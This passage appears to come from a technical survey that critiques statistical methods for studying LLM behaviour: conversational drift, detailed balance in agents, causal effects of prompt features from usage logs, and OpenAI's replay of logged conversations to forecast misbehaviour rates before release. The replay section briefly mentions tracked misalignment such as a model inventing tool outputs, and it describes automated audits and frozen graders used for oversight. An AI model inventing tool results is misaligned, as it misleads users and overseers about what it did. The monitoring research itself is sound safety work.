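| GPT-4.1 | −0.957 | 0.43 | 0.49 | −0.32 | 1.8 |
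| GPT-4.1, reminders | −1.250 | 0.43 | 0.63 | −0.89 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.049 | 0.47 | 0.49 | −0.75 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, reminders | −1.007 | 0.73 | 0.28 | −0.54 | 15.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.432 | 0.40 | 0.72 | −0.89 | 20.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reminders | −2.444 | 1.01 | 0.54 | −0.82 | 17.6 |

All six slopes are within 1.5 standard errors of −1. The average $R^2$ is 0.53 and the average rank correlation is −0.70, almost exactly what noise would give. (For normally distributed noise, the rank correlation is slightly weaker than the ordinary one.) Dongre and colleagues report that the slopes remained negative when they resampled the conversations, but slopes fitted to noise would also remain negative.

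Each fit also uses very little data. Eight turns give only seven changes between turns. The six rank correlations support this count, since all are multiples of 1/28, as they must be with seven points and no ties.

With the estimated slope of −2.444, each deviation would be about 1.4 times as large as the one before and in the opposite direction, so the system would not settle. After seven turns, the deviation would be about 13 times its original size. This estimate is most likely the result of noise, since its standard error is 1.0. The final turn may also have distorted the fit. Dongre and colleagues describe all the models as changing their behaviour at that turn, turn 8, which enters the regression only as the end of a change and never as a starting level. Their theoretical bound assumes that deviations shrink by a constant factor between 0 and 1, which means a slope between −1 and 0,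 but only one of the six slopes is in that range.

Conversations may still have memory. In such a short record, even a random walk, in which nothing pulls the level back, gives a negative slope on average. Measurement error also moves the slope of a persistent quantity towards −1, and these measurements look noisy. Dongre and colleagues write that GPT-4.1's divergence from itself stayed below 0.05, yet their fit for that model has an equilibrium of 1.8. The data do support the more modest claim that drift did not grow rapidly over these short conversations and that its average level differed between models.

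A larger dataset, from *The Assistant Axis* (2026), suggests that some memory exists, although the paper concludes that a reply depends mostly on the latest message and not on where the model was before. The paper tracks how closely a model's internal activity resembles that of its usual assistant character. Across 15,000 user messages per model, the latest message predicted the next reply's position on this measure well ($R^2$ of 0.53 to 0.77) but predicted the change from the previous reply poorly (0.10). If successive positions were unrelated, the change would have twice the variance of a position, and the message should explain about half as large a share of it, an $R^2$ of 0.27 to 0.38. The lower observed value of 0.10 suggests that the message also reflects the previous reply, so the conversation can carry a state forward through what the user writes.

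### Reminders and other deliberate pushes

Dongre and colleagues also ran an experiment, which is better evidence than the regression. They inserted a reminder of the goal at fixed turns, and divergence fell for all three models in τ-bench. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, rated each reply from 1 to 5 on how well it suited the simulated customer's goal, profile and situation, and these ratings rose.

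| Model in τ-bench | Divergence, without and with reminders | Judge's score, without and with reminders |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.83, 5.39 | 2.84, 3.30 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 6.82, 6.38 | 2.86, 3.38 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.88, 6.07 | 2.69, 3.42 |

These averages include the turns before the first reminder at turn 4, so they probably understate the effect on later replies. In the rewriting task, the estimated equilibrium fell for GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 8B but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for Llama 3.1 70B. Dongre and colleagues nevertheless describe the shift as consistently downward. The rise is small compared with the scatter around that fit (standard deviation about 5), so it isn't good evidence that reminders do harm.

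The reminders show that a developer can reduce drift, but they do not show that drift would have returned to a steady level without them. In *ContextEcho* (2026), a single reminder largely restored the usual assistant manner in long coding sessions, but it also raised the scores of models that had drifted little. This suggests that the reminder affects style in general rather than correcting drift.

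Dongre and colleagues did not use the undisturbed regression to forecast the effect of a reminder. With a slope near −1, a brief disturbance should have almost no effect one turn later. But a reminder stays in the conversation history, so it may keep affecting later turns. To test the regression model, a researcher would have to measure how the reminder's effect changes from turn to turn and compare it with $(1+b)^k$.

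*Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (Kaplanski, 2026) reports a similar test. Kaplanski repeatedly fed a small OpenAI model its own output for 30 steps, inserted text partway through some runs, and grouped the resulting text into clusters by similarity. Two runs with no insertion ended in different clusters about 35% of the time. Inserting 400 tokens raised this to about 67%, so roughly half of the apparent switching was ordinary randomness.

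Whether a loop recovered depended on how much history it kept. When it kept only its latest 12,000 characters, a 400-token insertion moved it out of its original cluster and it was still outside at the end in about 36% of runs. With the full history, this share reached 50% at about 400 tokens and 75–80% by 1,500. A loop can therefore appear to return to a steady state because the inserted text has dropped out of the model's memory, and an estimate of its response may not apply when it keeps a different amount of history.

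Some evidence also suggests that conversations have characteristic end states. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates between copies of the same model and found that each model tended to finish in its own region of a map of text meanings. Selected runs ended in similar regions when repeated with new random seeds. When the researchers paired different models, a model's end points moved towards its partner's.

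Ko and Geiping's numerical score for separation is less convincing evidence for the regions than the repeated runs. The score divides the average squared distance between two models' end points by the spread of one model's own end points, and they treat values above 1 as a sign of separation. But the numerator includes both models' spreads, so the score cannot be below 1, and two models with the same distribution of end points would score 2. Four of their eight models scored below 2.

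### Detailed balance in agents

An agent's work can also be described as a series of jumps between states, such as successive drafts of a formula. Song, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents*, report that these jumps approximately satisfy detailed balance, the condition under which the classical fluctuation-dissipation theorem holds. If they do, each state $f$ has a potential $V(f)$, like a height on a landscape, such that

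$$\log\frac{T(f\to g)}{T(g\to f)}=V(f)-V(g),$$

where $T(f\to g)$ is the probability of going from $f$ to $g$. The agent moves downhill more readily than uphill.

In their word task, the model receives a word whose letters add up to 100, with A as 1 and Z as 26, and has to produce another. ATTITUDE is one such word. In about 20,000 attempts each, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced only 5 valid words and Gemini 2.5 Flash 13, while GPT-5 Nano produced 645. Song and colleagues then looked for closed triplets, sets of three words with jumps in both directions between every pair. Differences in height cancel around a loop, so detailed balance requires

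$$T(f\to g)\,T(g\to h)\,T(h\to f)=T(f\to h)\,T(h\to g)\,T(g\to f).$$

For GPT-5 Nano, the two sides agreed within sampling error across the 140 triplets found. This check does not require estimating the potential.

They also studied an agent that searches for formulas to fit a dataset, with 50,228 recorded transitions among 7,484 formulas. They chose the potential that minimised a penalty for uphill moves, and found a correlation of 0.92 between its differences and the logarithms of the measured ratios.

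Fitting the potential to the same transitions weakens this test, because the potential has a free value for every state and can match any set of ratios perfectly if the observed pairs form no loops. Song and colleagues ran two controls. When they redrew the destinations at random and refitted the potential, the correlation fell to about 0.00 for the formula agent and 0.15 for GPT-5 Nano's word task. When they simulated data that satisfied detailed balance, the correlations were 0.97 and 0.90. The real values, 0.92 and 0.77, were much closer to the second set. Agents working with random strings of digits had correlations of only 0.37 and 0.43. The fit alone therefore doesn't explain the high correlation.

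The random control removes more than detailed balance, though, because it also makes every destination equally likely. An agent that ignores its current state and always draws the next one from the same distribution $q$ has the ratio $q(g)/q(f)$, which satisfies detailed balance exactly with $V=-\log q$. Independent draws therefore pass this test, as they do the regression on drift. A better control would shuffle the destinations while keeping how often each occurs, and a better fit would use some of the transitions to predict the rest.

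Selection may also bias the main correlation for the formula agent, which uses only 1,317 pairs with repeated jumps in both directions. The agent jumped in only one direction in another 18,935 pairs, which could include the clearest violations of detailed balance. Song and colleagues found that most of these one-way pairs were compatible with the fitted potential, but many of the jumps occurred only once, so this is a weak check.

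In their closest test of a return to a steady state, they started the word task from 100 different words, including meaningless strings. Within ten steps, 89 of Claude's chains and 99 of Gemini's reached ATTITUDE. This shows a strong tendency to end at the same word, but an agent that ignored its starting word would do the same.

### From a potential to a predicted response

If an agent satisfies detailed balance, its response to a small change in the potential should in principle be predictable from its undisturbed transitions. Song and colleagues do not test this. They do calculate that if an agent generated several candidates and accepted a new state only when at least $n$ agreed, differences in potential should be multiplied by about $n$ for rare transitions. They check this approximation numerically, but not with a real agent.

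Song and Zhu (2026), in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, come closer to a forecast. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to choose which of eight safety tests to run next and, in a separate task, which of twelve steps to take next in a physics problem. Before training, they sampled the model to measure $Q_{ij}$, the probability of going from state $i$ to state $j$. To predict the probabilities after training, they applied the reweighting identity for training with a KL penalty to transitions instead of replies, using a reward $R_{ij}$ for each transition. The predicted and measured changes in probability correlated at 0.76 in the safety task and 0.89 in the physics task.

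This tests the theory against actual training, but it is only partly a forecast because Song and Zhu fitted the strength of the effect to the measured training rounds. The fitted strength was about a third of what the theory implied. The reweighting also doesn't require the original model to satisfy detailed balance. Their results suggest that training can create much of the potential structure. The correlation that measures this structure rose from 0.10 to 0.51 when they trained a Gemma model. When they made the reward depend strongly on the particular transition as well as the destination, the final correlation for Qwen was 0.46 instead of 0.78. These results make it less likely that Song and colleagues are right to conjecture that detailed balance is a general law of language models.

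### Hidden anchors in group discussions

When several models discuss a question, each may be influenced by the others' answers and also tend toward an answer of its own. Pokharel and Dantu try to separate these influences using only transcripts in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026). Three copies of a model diagnose a disease from a list of symptoms, giving probabilities for their top five candidates. In each of five further rounds, every copy sees its own previous answer and one neighbour's, then answers again.

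If $x_i$ is agent $i$'s probabilities and $x_j$ is its neighbour's, the model of the discussion is

$$x_i(k+1)-x_i(k)=-\alpha\,(x_i-x_j)-\beta_i\,(x_i-b_i),$$

with the opinions on the right taken at round $k$. The number $\alpha$ measures the pull of the neighbour, $b_i$ is the hidden anchor, and $\beta_i$ measures the anchor's pull. Multiplying out the last term gives $-\beta_i x_i+\beta_i b_i$. A least-squares regression on the observed changes therefore estimates $\alpha$, $\beta_i$ and the product $\beta_i b_i$, but the anchor never appears alone. The researchers have to divide the product by the estimated $\beta_i$.

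This division is unreliable when $\beta_i$ is small or uncertain, and Pokharel and Dantu accept that a single run identifies only the product. If an opinion barely moves, even the product is uncertain. For example, near a probability of 0.5, a pull of 0.2 towards 0.9 and one of 0.4 towards 0.7 both raise the opinion by 0.08 per round. With five changes per run, the confidence interval for $\beta_i$ included zero in 46% of cases for Llama 3.1 70B, 73% for Qwen3-32B and 87% for gpt-oss-20b.

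They therefore combined runs of the same medical case. They fitted the model to two runs and used it to predict the changes in a third. The table shows the average $R^2$ over ten cases. The simpler model includes the pull of the neighbour but no anchor.

| Model | With hidden anchor | Without anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −0.94 | 0.13 |

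One case accounts for nearly all of the negative result for gpt-oss. Without it, the average is about zero, which is still worse than the simpler model. Only the Llama results clearly support an anchor.

Pokharel and Dantu introduced the anchor because the probability of the correct disease often rose above every agent's initial estimate, which cannot happen if agents only average their opinions. Small rises are weak evidence for an anchor because, with three initial values and fifteen later ones, independent noise would put the highest value in a later round 83% of the time. All three models exceeded their initial range by at least 0.02 in about 75% of runs. Rises of more than 0.10 are more informative, and they occurred in 77% of Llama's runs but only about a quarter of the other models' runs.

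Llama's score of 0.44 doesn't prove there is a pull either, because independent answers around a known average would score 0.5. But pure noise would also give a $\beta_i$ of about 1, and the fitted values averaged about 0.35 for all three models, so the agents' opinions probably do carry over from one round to the next. A researcher could test whether $\alpha$ and $\beta_i$ describe real influences by replacing one agent's answer and checking whether its neighbour's answer changes as much as the fitted model predicts. Pokharel and Dantu did not run this experiment.

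## Estimating the effect of prompt features from usage logs

Companies that run chatbots keep large logs of prompts and replies, which a developer might use to study whether polite, misspelled or longer prompts cause different answers. The logs contain many prompts with and without each feature, so the developer can compare the replies without running an experiment. But people who write politely may also ask for different things, which could itself explain a difference in the replies.

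Let the treatment $T$ be 1 if a prompt is polite and 0 if it is not, and let the outcome $Y$ be 1 if the reply solves the user's task. The average effect is

$$\tau=P(Y=1\mid do(T=1))-P(Y=1\mid do(T=0)),$$

the change in the success rate if someone made every prompt polite instead of making every prompt impolite. The log directly gives only $P(Y=1\mid T=1)-P(Y=1\mid T=0)$.

### A gap with no effect behind it

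Suppose a model solves 90% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, whatever the user's tone. Suppose also that 80% of polite prompts and 30% of impolite ones are for easy tasks. Polite prompts then succeed $0.8\times90+0.2\times50=82\%$ of the time and impolite ones $0.3\times90+0.7\times50=62\%$. Tone has no effect on success in this example, but task difficulty confounds the comparison and produces a 20-point gap.

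The simplest remedy is stratification, which means comparing polite and impolite prompts of the same difficulty. Both gaps are zero here. To get one number for the whole log, the developer averages over the confounder $Z$ in the proportions in which it occurs overall:

$$P(Y\mid do(T))=\sum_z P(Y\mid T,Z=z)\,P(Z=z).$$

Suppose the log has equal numbers of polite and impolite prompts. Then 55% of its tasks are easy, and the formula gives 72% for either tone.

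Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, applied this formula to training data. For example, they asked whether a model completes "Barack Obama was born in" with the place that appears most often near his name. They estimated such effects for 32 models without retraining any. The estimates are only as reliable as the choice of $Z$, which the researchers based on a causal graph they drew up by discussion, and they did not check the estimates by retraining a model.

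Weighting gives the same result and works better when there are many confounders. The propensity $e(Z)$ is the probability that a prompt is polite, given its confounders $Z$. In a log of 1,000 polite and 1,000 impolite prompts, $e$ is 800/1,100 for easy tasks and 200/900 for hard ones. Each polite prompt gets the weight $1/e$, and each impolite prompt gets $1/(1-e)$.

| Prompts | Number | Success rate | Weight | Weighted number |
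|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite, easy | 800 | 90% | 1.375 | 1,100 |
| Polite, hard | 200 | 50% | 4.5 | 900 |
| Impolite, easy | 300 | 90% | 3.667 | 1,100 |
| Impolite, hard | 700 | 50% | 1.286 | 900 |

After weighting, the polite and impolite groups contain the same mix of tasks, and both succeed 72% of the time. Weighting also makes the estimate less precise, because 200 polite prompts now count as 900.

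Real logs record long texts, retrieved documents and user details instead of a single label for difficulty. For such data, *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) recommends double machine learning. One flexible model predicts the outcome from the context, another predicts the treatment from the context, and the analyst regresses the outcome residuals on the treatment residuals. In the example, the residuals for success and failure are unrelated to tone. The inverse of $C(0)$ makes the same adjustment in the formula for lagged correlations.

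All these methods remove only the confounding that the recorded variables capture. Suppose an automatic classifier labels difficulty correctly for 80% of tasks. Stratifying by its labels reduces the gap only from 20 points to 14, because many of the impolite prompts labeled easy are actually hard.

Some routine checks cannot detect this problem. *Rethinking Software Empirical Studies with Structural Causal Models* (2026) estimates the effects of different prompts by matching, stratification and weighting, and validates the estimates with placebo and random-cause tests. A placebo test typically replaces the treatment with random noise, which should make the effect vanish, and a random-cause test typically adds a random variable to the confounders, which should leave the estimate unchanged. The classifier-adjusted estimate would pass both tests despite being 14 points off.

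### What is special about language models

A doctor's choice of treatment may depend on things that no record mentions. A language model has no such private information. Suppose the log holds the complete context $x$, including the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the conversation so far, the results of any tools, the model version and the sampling settings. The reply is then a function of $x$ and random sampling noise, and the noise is independent of $x$. So

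$$P(\text{reply}\mid X=x)=P(\text{reply}\mid do(X=x)),$$

and someone who holds all of $x$ faces no hidden confounder.

Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) build on a similar assumption in *The Partial Testimony of Logs* and explain its limits. The assumption covers what the model writes but not how users judge it. A reader who likes concise prose may choose a model known for it and also rate its summaries generously, so ratings remain confounded even when the replies are not. The assumption also fails for whole conversations, where the user's unrecorded mood or knowledge affects every later message. Developers can avoid both problems by using an outcome computed from a single reply, such as its length or whether its code passes a fixed test.

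This advantage is hard to use. The equation above concerns one exact context, and nearly every context in a log is unique. Politeness is also a property of the text itself, so once the full prompt is known, the propensity is exactly 0 or 1 and coverage fails completely. To get any coverage, the analyst has to replace the prompt with a summary, such as its topic, length and difficulty. Whatever the summary omits can again be a confounder, so the analyst has to assume that the omitted details don't matter.

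A prompt feature also rarely changes alone. A user who adds "could you please" makes the prompt longer and turns a command into a question. The effect of politeness with everything else fixed may not be well defined, and a developer has to decide which accompanying changes to include in the effect.

Outsiders are worse off, because they usually see the user's messages and the replies but not the system prompt or the state of the tools. If one company's customer-service bot has polite customers and instructions to answer briefly, politeness will appear to shorten replies in pooled transcripts. Hidden instructions can also change at the same time as the model. InfoQ (2026), a software news site, reports that on 16 April 2026, the day Anthropic released the model Opus 4.7, it added a system prompt limit of 25 words between tool calls and 100 words for final responses. Weeks of internal testing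 had shown no regression, but later tests found a 3% drop in quality from the change for both Opus 4.7 and its predecessor, and Anthropic reversed it on 20 April. An outsider comparing transcripts from before and after the release could easily have blamed the new model for the drop.

### Checking the estimates against edited texts

These estimators can be tested on data where the true effect is known. The classic benchmark is *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022), which is built from restaurant reviews. Crowdworkers edited 2,299 real reviews, changing one aspect at a time (food, service, ambiance or noise) and keeping the rest as it was, for example by turning excellent lobster into terrible lobster. This produced 15,089 texts in all. The researchers trained language models to predict a review's star rating and ran them on the original and edited versions. The difference in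 a model's output between two versions is the true response to the edit, and each estimator had to predict it without seeing the edited text.

The table gives the errors for BERT, a small language model from Google, when it predicts ratings of one to five stars. A direction error of 0 is perfect, and an error of 1 means no relation to the true effect. The size error ignores direction, and the overall error counts both.

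| Method | Direction error | Size error | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw difference between groups | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Regression on all four aspects | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Matching with another real review | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| INLP | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| CausaLM | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| TCAV | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.11 | 0.56 | 1.25 |
| Random guess | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |

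The first three methods, like an analysis of logs, need only texts, labels and the model's outputs. The next four need access to the model's internals or its training. INLP and CausaLM try to remove an aspect from the model's internal representation of the text, while TCAV and ConceptSHAP measure how strongly the output depends on it. Matching, a simpler method that finds a real review with the desired combination of aspects and compares the outputs, mostly did better than these four. TCAV and ConceptSHAP predicted the direction of the effect no better than guessing.

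Adjusting with regression reduced the overall error only modestly, from 0.82 to 0.74, compared with 0.94 for random guessing. These errors are for individual reviews, which are much harder to predict than an average. Some of the error also comes from the standard used for comparison, because two workers with the same editing goal produced different texts, though the resulting ratings usually differed by no more than one star. Abraham and colleagues did not score the methods on average effects, which a developer reading a usage log normally wants.

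Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) question in *LIBERTy* whether a human edit is the right standard. They specified a causal model for each of three tasks: predicting workplace violence from interviews with nurses, detecting a disease from a patient's description, and screening job applicants. In the applicant model, for instance, gender affects education and work experience, which in turn affect the applicant's quality. They drew values for each model's variables and had GPT-4o write a text from them. For the counterfactual, they changed one variable, updated every variable it affects, and had GPT-4o write the text again with the same fictional author and outline.

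Matching again did best. The top version, which found similar texts using a model trained on the same task, had an average error of 0.34 and put two effects in the right order 74% of the time. Asking a language model to write the counterfactual gave an error of 0.55 and the right order 49% of the time, which is about chance. In earlier work on CEBaB, such machine-written edits had beaten matching. Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal to CEBaB's use of human-written edits as the standard. People and language models both make minimal edits, so the model mainly had to imitate a human editor. But a change in the underlying cause, such as an applicant's gender, may also change the work history, which a minimal edit leaves alone.

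Which standard is right depends on what the developer plans to change. A minimal edit is the right comparison if the developer plans to insert "please" into every prompt automatically. But if the plan is to make users calmer, their prompts may also become longer and clearer, and the effect should include those changes.

The best matching method was also far more accurate for a small model trained on the task (error 0.16) than for GPT-4o without such training (0.48). This suggests the method would probably be less accurate on logs from general-purpose chatbots, which resemble the GPT-4o case.

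### Politeness and prompt edits

To estimate the effect of politeness, Alavi, Nozari and Luangrath (2025), in *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption*, took 20,000 English prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They had GPT-4-Turbo rewrite each prompt in the opposite tone, sent both versions to the same model, and kept the 15,961 pairs whose lengths differed by at most five tokens. They chose this method over a regression on the logged replies because any list of a prompt's characteristics leaves out some of the information in it.

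Replies to the polite versions averaged 483 tokens and replies to the others 496, a difference of 12.4. After adjusting for prompt length, Alavi and colleagues report an effect of 14.4 tokens, with a standard error of 3.3. The estimates differ by two tokens because polite versions were two tokens longer on average, and each extra prompt token went with about one extra reply token. The unadjusted difference better predicts what happens when users start to write politely, because the extra words are part of being polite. The adjustment also reintroduces an observational assumption, since the slope for prompt length comes largely from comparing different prompts.

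GPT-4-Turbo did not always change only the tone when told to. In a sample of the excluded pairs, the larger differences in length came mainly from the model also correcting grammatical errors. A study of misspelled prompts would have the reverse problem, since a model told to change only the spelling might also change the tone.

The experiment shows that tone had a small effect on one model, around 3% of reply length. It doesn't show whether an estimate from logs would have been right, because Alavi and colleagues discarded the original replies. A useful test would be to compare logged replies to polite prompts with logged replies to impolite ones, with and without adjustment, and check both estimates against the result of the rewriting. This would take little work.

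Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, apply propensity weights to an unusual kind of log. They analysed 2,095 edits made by a prompt optimiser, a program that repeatedly edits a prompt to raise a model's score on some task. The treatment was an increase in some feature of the prompt, the outcome was the change in accuracy, and the propensity model used the state of the prompt before the edit. Weighting moved the estimates by 1.8 points on average, which is substantial when the notable effects are between 6 and 10 points.

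When GPT-4o scored the prompt features, 11 of 60 comparisons were significant at the 5% level, compared with about three expected by chance. Two remained significant after correction for multiple testing. In tasks that require following a sequence of steps, redundant or irrelevant text was associated with a 6.0-point loss, and encouragement to self-monitor with a 6.2-point gain. In a separate analysis of inserted phrases, instructions such as "make sure to" were associated with a 10.3-point loss in mathematics, but the raw loss was 27.7 points on one of the two datasets and 1.9 on the other.

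These results are suggestive at best. Gong and Wen check them without relying on GPT-4o's scores by using a prompt's word count as a stand-in for redundant text, and they say the two measures agree. But in the sequential tasks, a higher word count went with a 9.7-point gain, the opposite sign from the estimate for redundant text. Gong and Wen call their estimates associations rather than effects because of the remaining confounders. An optimiser tends to add instructions after a prompt has failed, and it often makes several edits at once. Here too, researchers could easily run the missing test by inserting one type of phrase into randomly chosen prompts and measuring the accuracy.

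Jin and Syrgkanis compared log-based estimates with randomised ones, although their treatment was the choice of model rather than a feature of the prompt. They simulated users whose hidden preferences affected both which of 20 models they chose and how they rated that model's news summaries. They measured the average score lost (on a scale from 0 to 1) by following an estimator's recommendation instead of picking the best model for each article.

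| Data | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 2,000 logged ratings | 0.0128 |
| 20,000 logged ratings | 0.0123 |
| 20 randomised ratings | 0.0140–0.0170 |
| 200 randomised ratings | 0.0118–0.0121 |

Ten times as much logged data barely improved the estimates, and 200 randomised ratings did about as well as 20,000 logged ones. But the confounding did little harm in this benchmark, and the log gave better estimates than an experiment with only 20 randomised ratings. The log alone also did better at estimating each model's average score, with a typical error of 0.048, compared with 0.084 for experiments of 100 to 800 ratings. The best method for that task had a typical error of 0.020. It used the log to learn which features of a summary matter and the randomised ratings to learn how much each one matters. A small experiment seems most useful as a supplement to a log.

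### Natural experiments

In a natural experiment, an event changes what some users receive for reasons unrelated to what they ask. This can remove even unmeasured confounding, but each kind of natural experiment must meet its own condition.

| Event | Comparison | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Staged rollout | Users who have the change against users still waiting, on the same dates | The order of the rollout is unrelated to users' tasks and habits |
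| Outage that moves users to a backup model | Requests during the outage against requests just before and after | The outage does not change who sends requests or what they ask |
| Routing fault | Affected requests against unaffected ones, on the same dates | Whether the fault hits a request is unrelated to its content |

A rollout that starts with paying customers violates the condition in the first row. An outage violates its condition if people with difficult tasks decide to wait. Each event must also affect the outcome only through the change being studied.

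Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a routing fault that began on 5 August 2025 and sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. A change in load balancing on 29 August increased the share, which peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August (InfoQ, 2025). Many other users saw normal performance on the same days, so anyone with the routing records could compare affected and unaffected users.

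Such a comparison depends heavily on knowing the system. Kellogg (2025), in *Anthropic full postmortem*, notes that the routing was "sticky", so a session that reached the wrong server tended to stay there. An analyst should therefore compare sessions, not single requests, and should count the sessions that users abandoned after a bad reply. The wrong servers were apparently set up for very long inputs. If long prompts were more likely to go there by mistake, the condition fails. Comparing the lengths of affected and unaffected prompts would help reveal this. A different bug corrupted some of Sonnet 4's output between 25 August and 2 September. The cleanest period is thus 5 to 24 August, when the fault hit few requests but no other known bug affected the model.

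The fault also qualifies the claim that a language model has no hidden confounders. Identical prompts with identical settings could get replies of different quality depending on the server, so the complete context should also include the server.

An event like this reveals only the effect of a server. To estimate the effect of a prompt feature, we need something that changes how users write. Suppose an app introduces a button that rewords prompts politely, and some users get it first for technical reasons. Among users with the button, 60% of prompts are polite and 71% succeed, compared with 20% and 73% among the rest. If the button affects success only through tone, politeness changes the success rate by $-2/0.4=-5$ points for the prompts whose tone the button changed. Economists call the button an instrument. The estimate is wrong if the button also corrects spelling, as GPT-4-Turbo did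 when it rewrote prompts.

Random variation is more plentiful for features of replies. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, point out that when a chatbot samples its replies, each user is randomly assigned one, as in a small experiment. They propose logging at least one reply that the user could have received but did not, along with its probability relative to the reply the user saw. Suppose one reply is friendly, the other is neutral, and each was equally likely to be shown. Across all such pairs, the users who saw the friendly reply differ only by chance from those who saw the neutral one, even if the system tailors both replies to the user in ways nobody recorded.

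The method estimates the effect of friendly replies as this chatbot writes them, including the effect of any extra length that tends to come with friendliness. Athey and colleagues argue that this is the relevant effect for a company that plans to make the chatbot's replies friendlier. The method cannot measure the effect of a user's own politeness, because users do not choose their tone at random with known probabilities.

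## Replaying recorded conversations through a new model

Replacing a model with its successor is usually too large a change for a linear forecast, and the old model's logs contain none of the new model's replies. But before release, the developer can run the new model on messages that users have already sent. OpenAI has done this for several models and compared the resulting forecasts with the models' behavior after release.

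### From old conversations to a forecast

The procedure that Williams and colleagues use at OpenAI goes as follows.

1. Take a uniform sample of user messages from recent production traffic, and have the candidate model reply to each one, given the conversation so far (the prefix).
2. Run an automated audit over the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody tracks yet.
3. Write a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour and freeze it. A separate model uses the prompt to label replies.
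4. Take the share of replies with each label as the forecast, and publish it.
5. After release, apply the same graders to the model's real replies and compare the two rates.

Freezing the graders matters because a grader that changed between steps 4 and 5 could create a difference or hide one.

In symbols, let $D_Y(h)$ be the probability of prefix $h$ in the traffic of the old model $Y$, and let $P_X(c\mid h)$ be the probability that the new model $X$ answers $h$ with misbehaviour $c$. Replay estimates

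$$r_c(X\to Y)=\sum_h D_Y(h)\,P_X(c\mid h),$$

and the rate after release is

$$r_c(X)=\sum_h D_X(h)\,P_X(c\mid h).$$

The inputs, $D_Y$, are observational, but switching from $P_Y$ to $P_X$ is an intervention. The forecast assumes that the mix of prefixes stays about the same after release and that the model behaves in replay as it would in real use.

The idea comes from search advertising. In *Counterfactual reasoning and learning systems* (2013), Léon Bottou and colleagues asked how users' clicks would have changed if a search engine had placed its ads differently. They treated the new placement rule as an intervention on one part of the system and kept the rest as recorded. They estimated the effect by weighting each recorded outcome by $P'(a\mid x)/P(a\mid x)$, where $P(a\mid x)$ is the probability that the old system chose action $a$ in situation $x$, and $P'(a\mid x)$ is the probability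 that the new one would.

Reweighting works badly for chatbots because the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. If the new model makes each token of a 500-token reply 10% more likely than the old one did, the weight is $1.1^{500}$, or about $5\times10^{20}$, and that reply outweighs the rest of the log. Reweighting also gives no information about replies that the old model never writes. Generating new replies avoids both problems, but it loses users' reactions, the equivalent of clicks in an advertising log. This loss also limits the audit. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes finding unknown faults in live conversations from how users respond, which a replay can't do because users never respond to the new replies.

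### Forecasts for the GPT-5 series

Williams and colleagues tested replay on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They covered the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, giving three model changes to forecast. Of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour they tracked, 11 involve harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and nine involve misalignment, such as inventing the output of a tool. The conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data. They excluded business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the misbehaviour rates may not hold for those.

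The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before release, then made the simulation more realistic and registered final forecasts on 20 April. GPT-5.4 was in use by then, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day.

The simplest forecast is whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. The team compared replay with Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI test of real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. It covers nine of the content categories. In those categories, misbehaviour rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next 13 times. Replay correctly forecast the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and Challenging Prompts 7 (54%). Across all 20 categories, replay correctly forecast the direction of 84% of changes this large.

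Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concern extremism. Every model scored 0% unsafe on those prompts, so the test predicted no change each time. Without extremism, replay scores 9 out of 10 and Challenging Prompts scores 7. Replay still looks better, but much of its lead comes from this one rare category. With the smaller changes included, replay scores 20 out of 27 and Challenging Prompts scores 16.

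Forecasting the rate itself is harder. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 replies would be about 15 or 6.7. Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithms of the forecast and actual rates, but this is high partly because some misbehaviours are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for a forecast that assumes no change from GPT-5.2. Both forecasts have a median error of about a factor of 1.5.

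All of these tests come from OpenAI, which holds the private logs. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) proposes that outsiders replay public conversations instead, although this gives less accurate forecasts.

### Why replay did not beat a guess of no change

The team's main preregistered hypothesis was that replay would forecast GPT-5.4's rates better than a guess of no change from GPT-5.2. The data did not support this hypothesis. The no-change guess, which amounts to forecasting a response of zero, was hard to beat because many rates barely moved between the two models.

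The result also depends on the score. If a misbehaviour occurs in a share $q$ of replies and the forecast is $p$, the loss per reply is

$$-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p).$$

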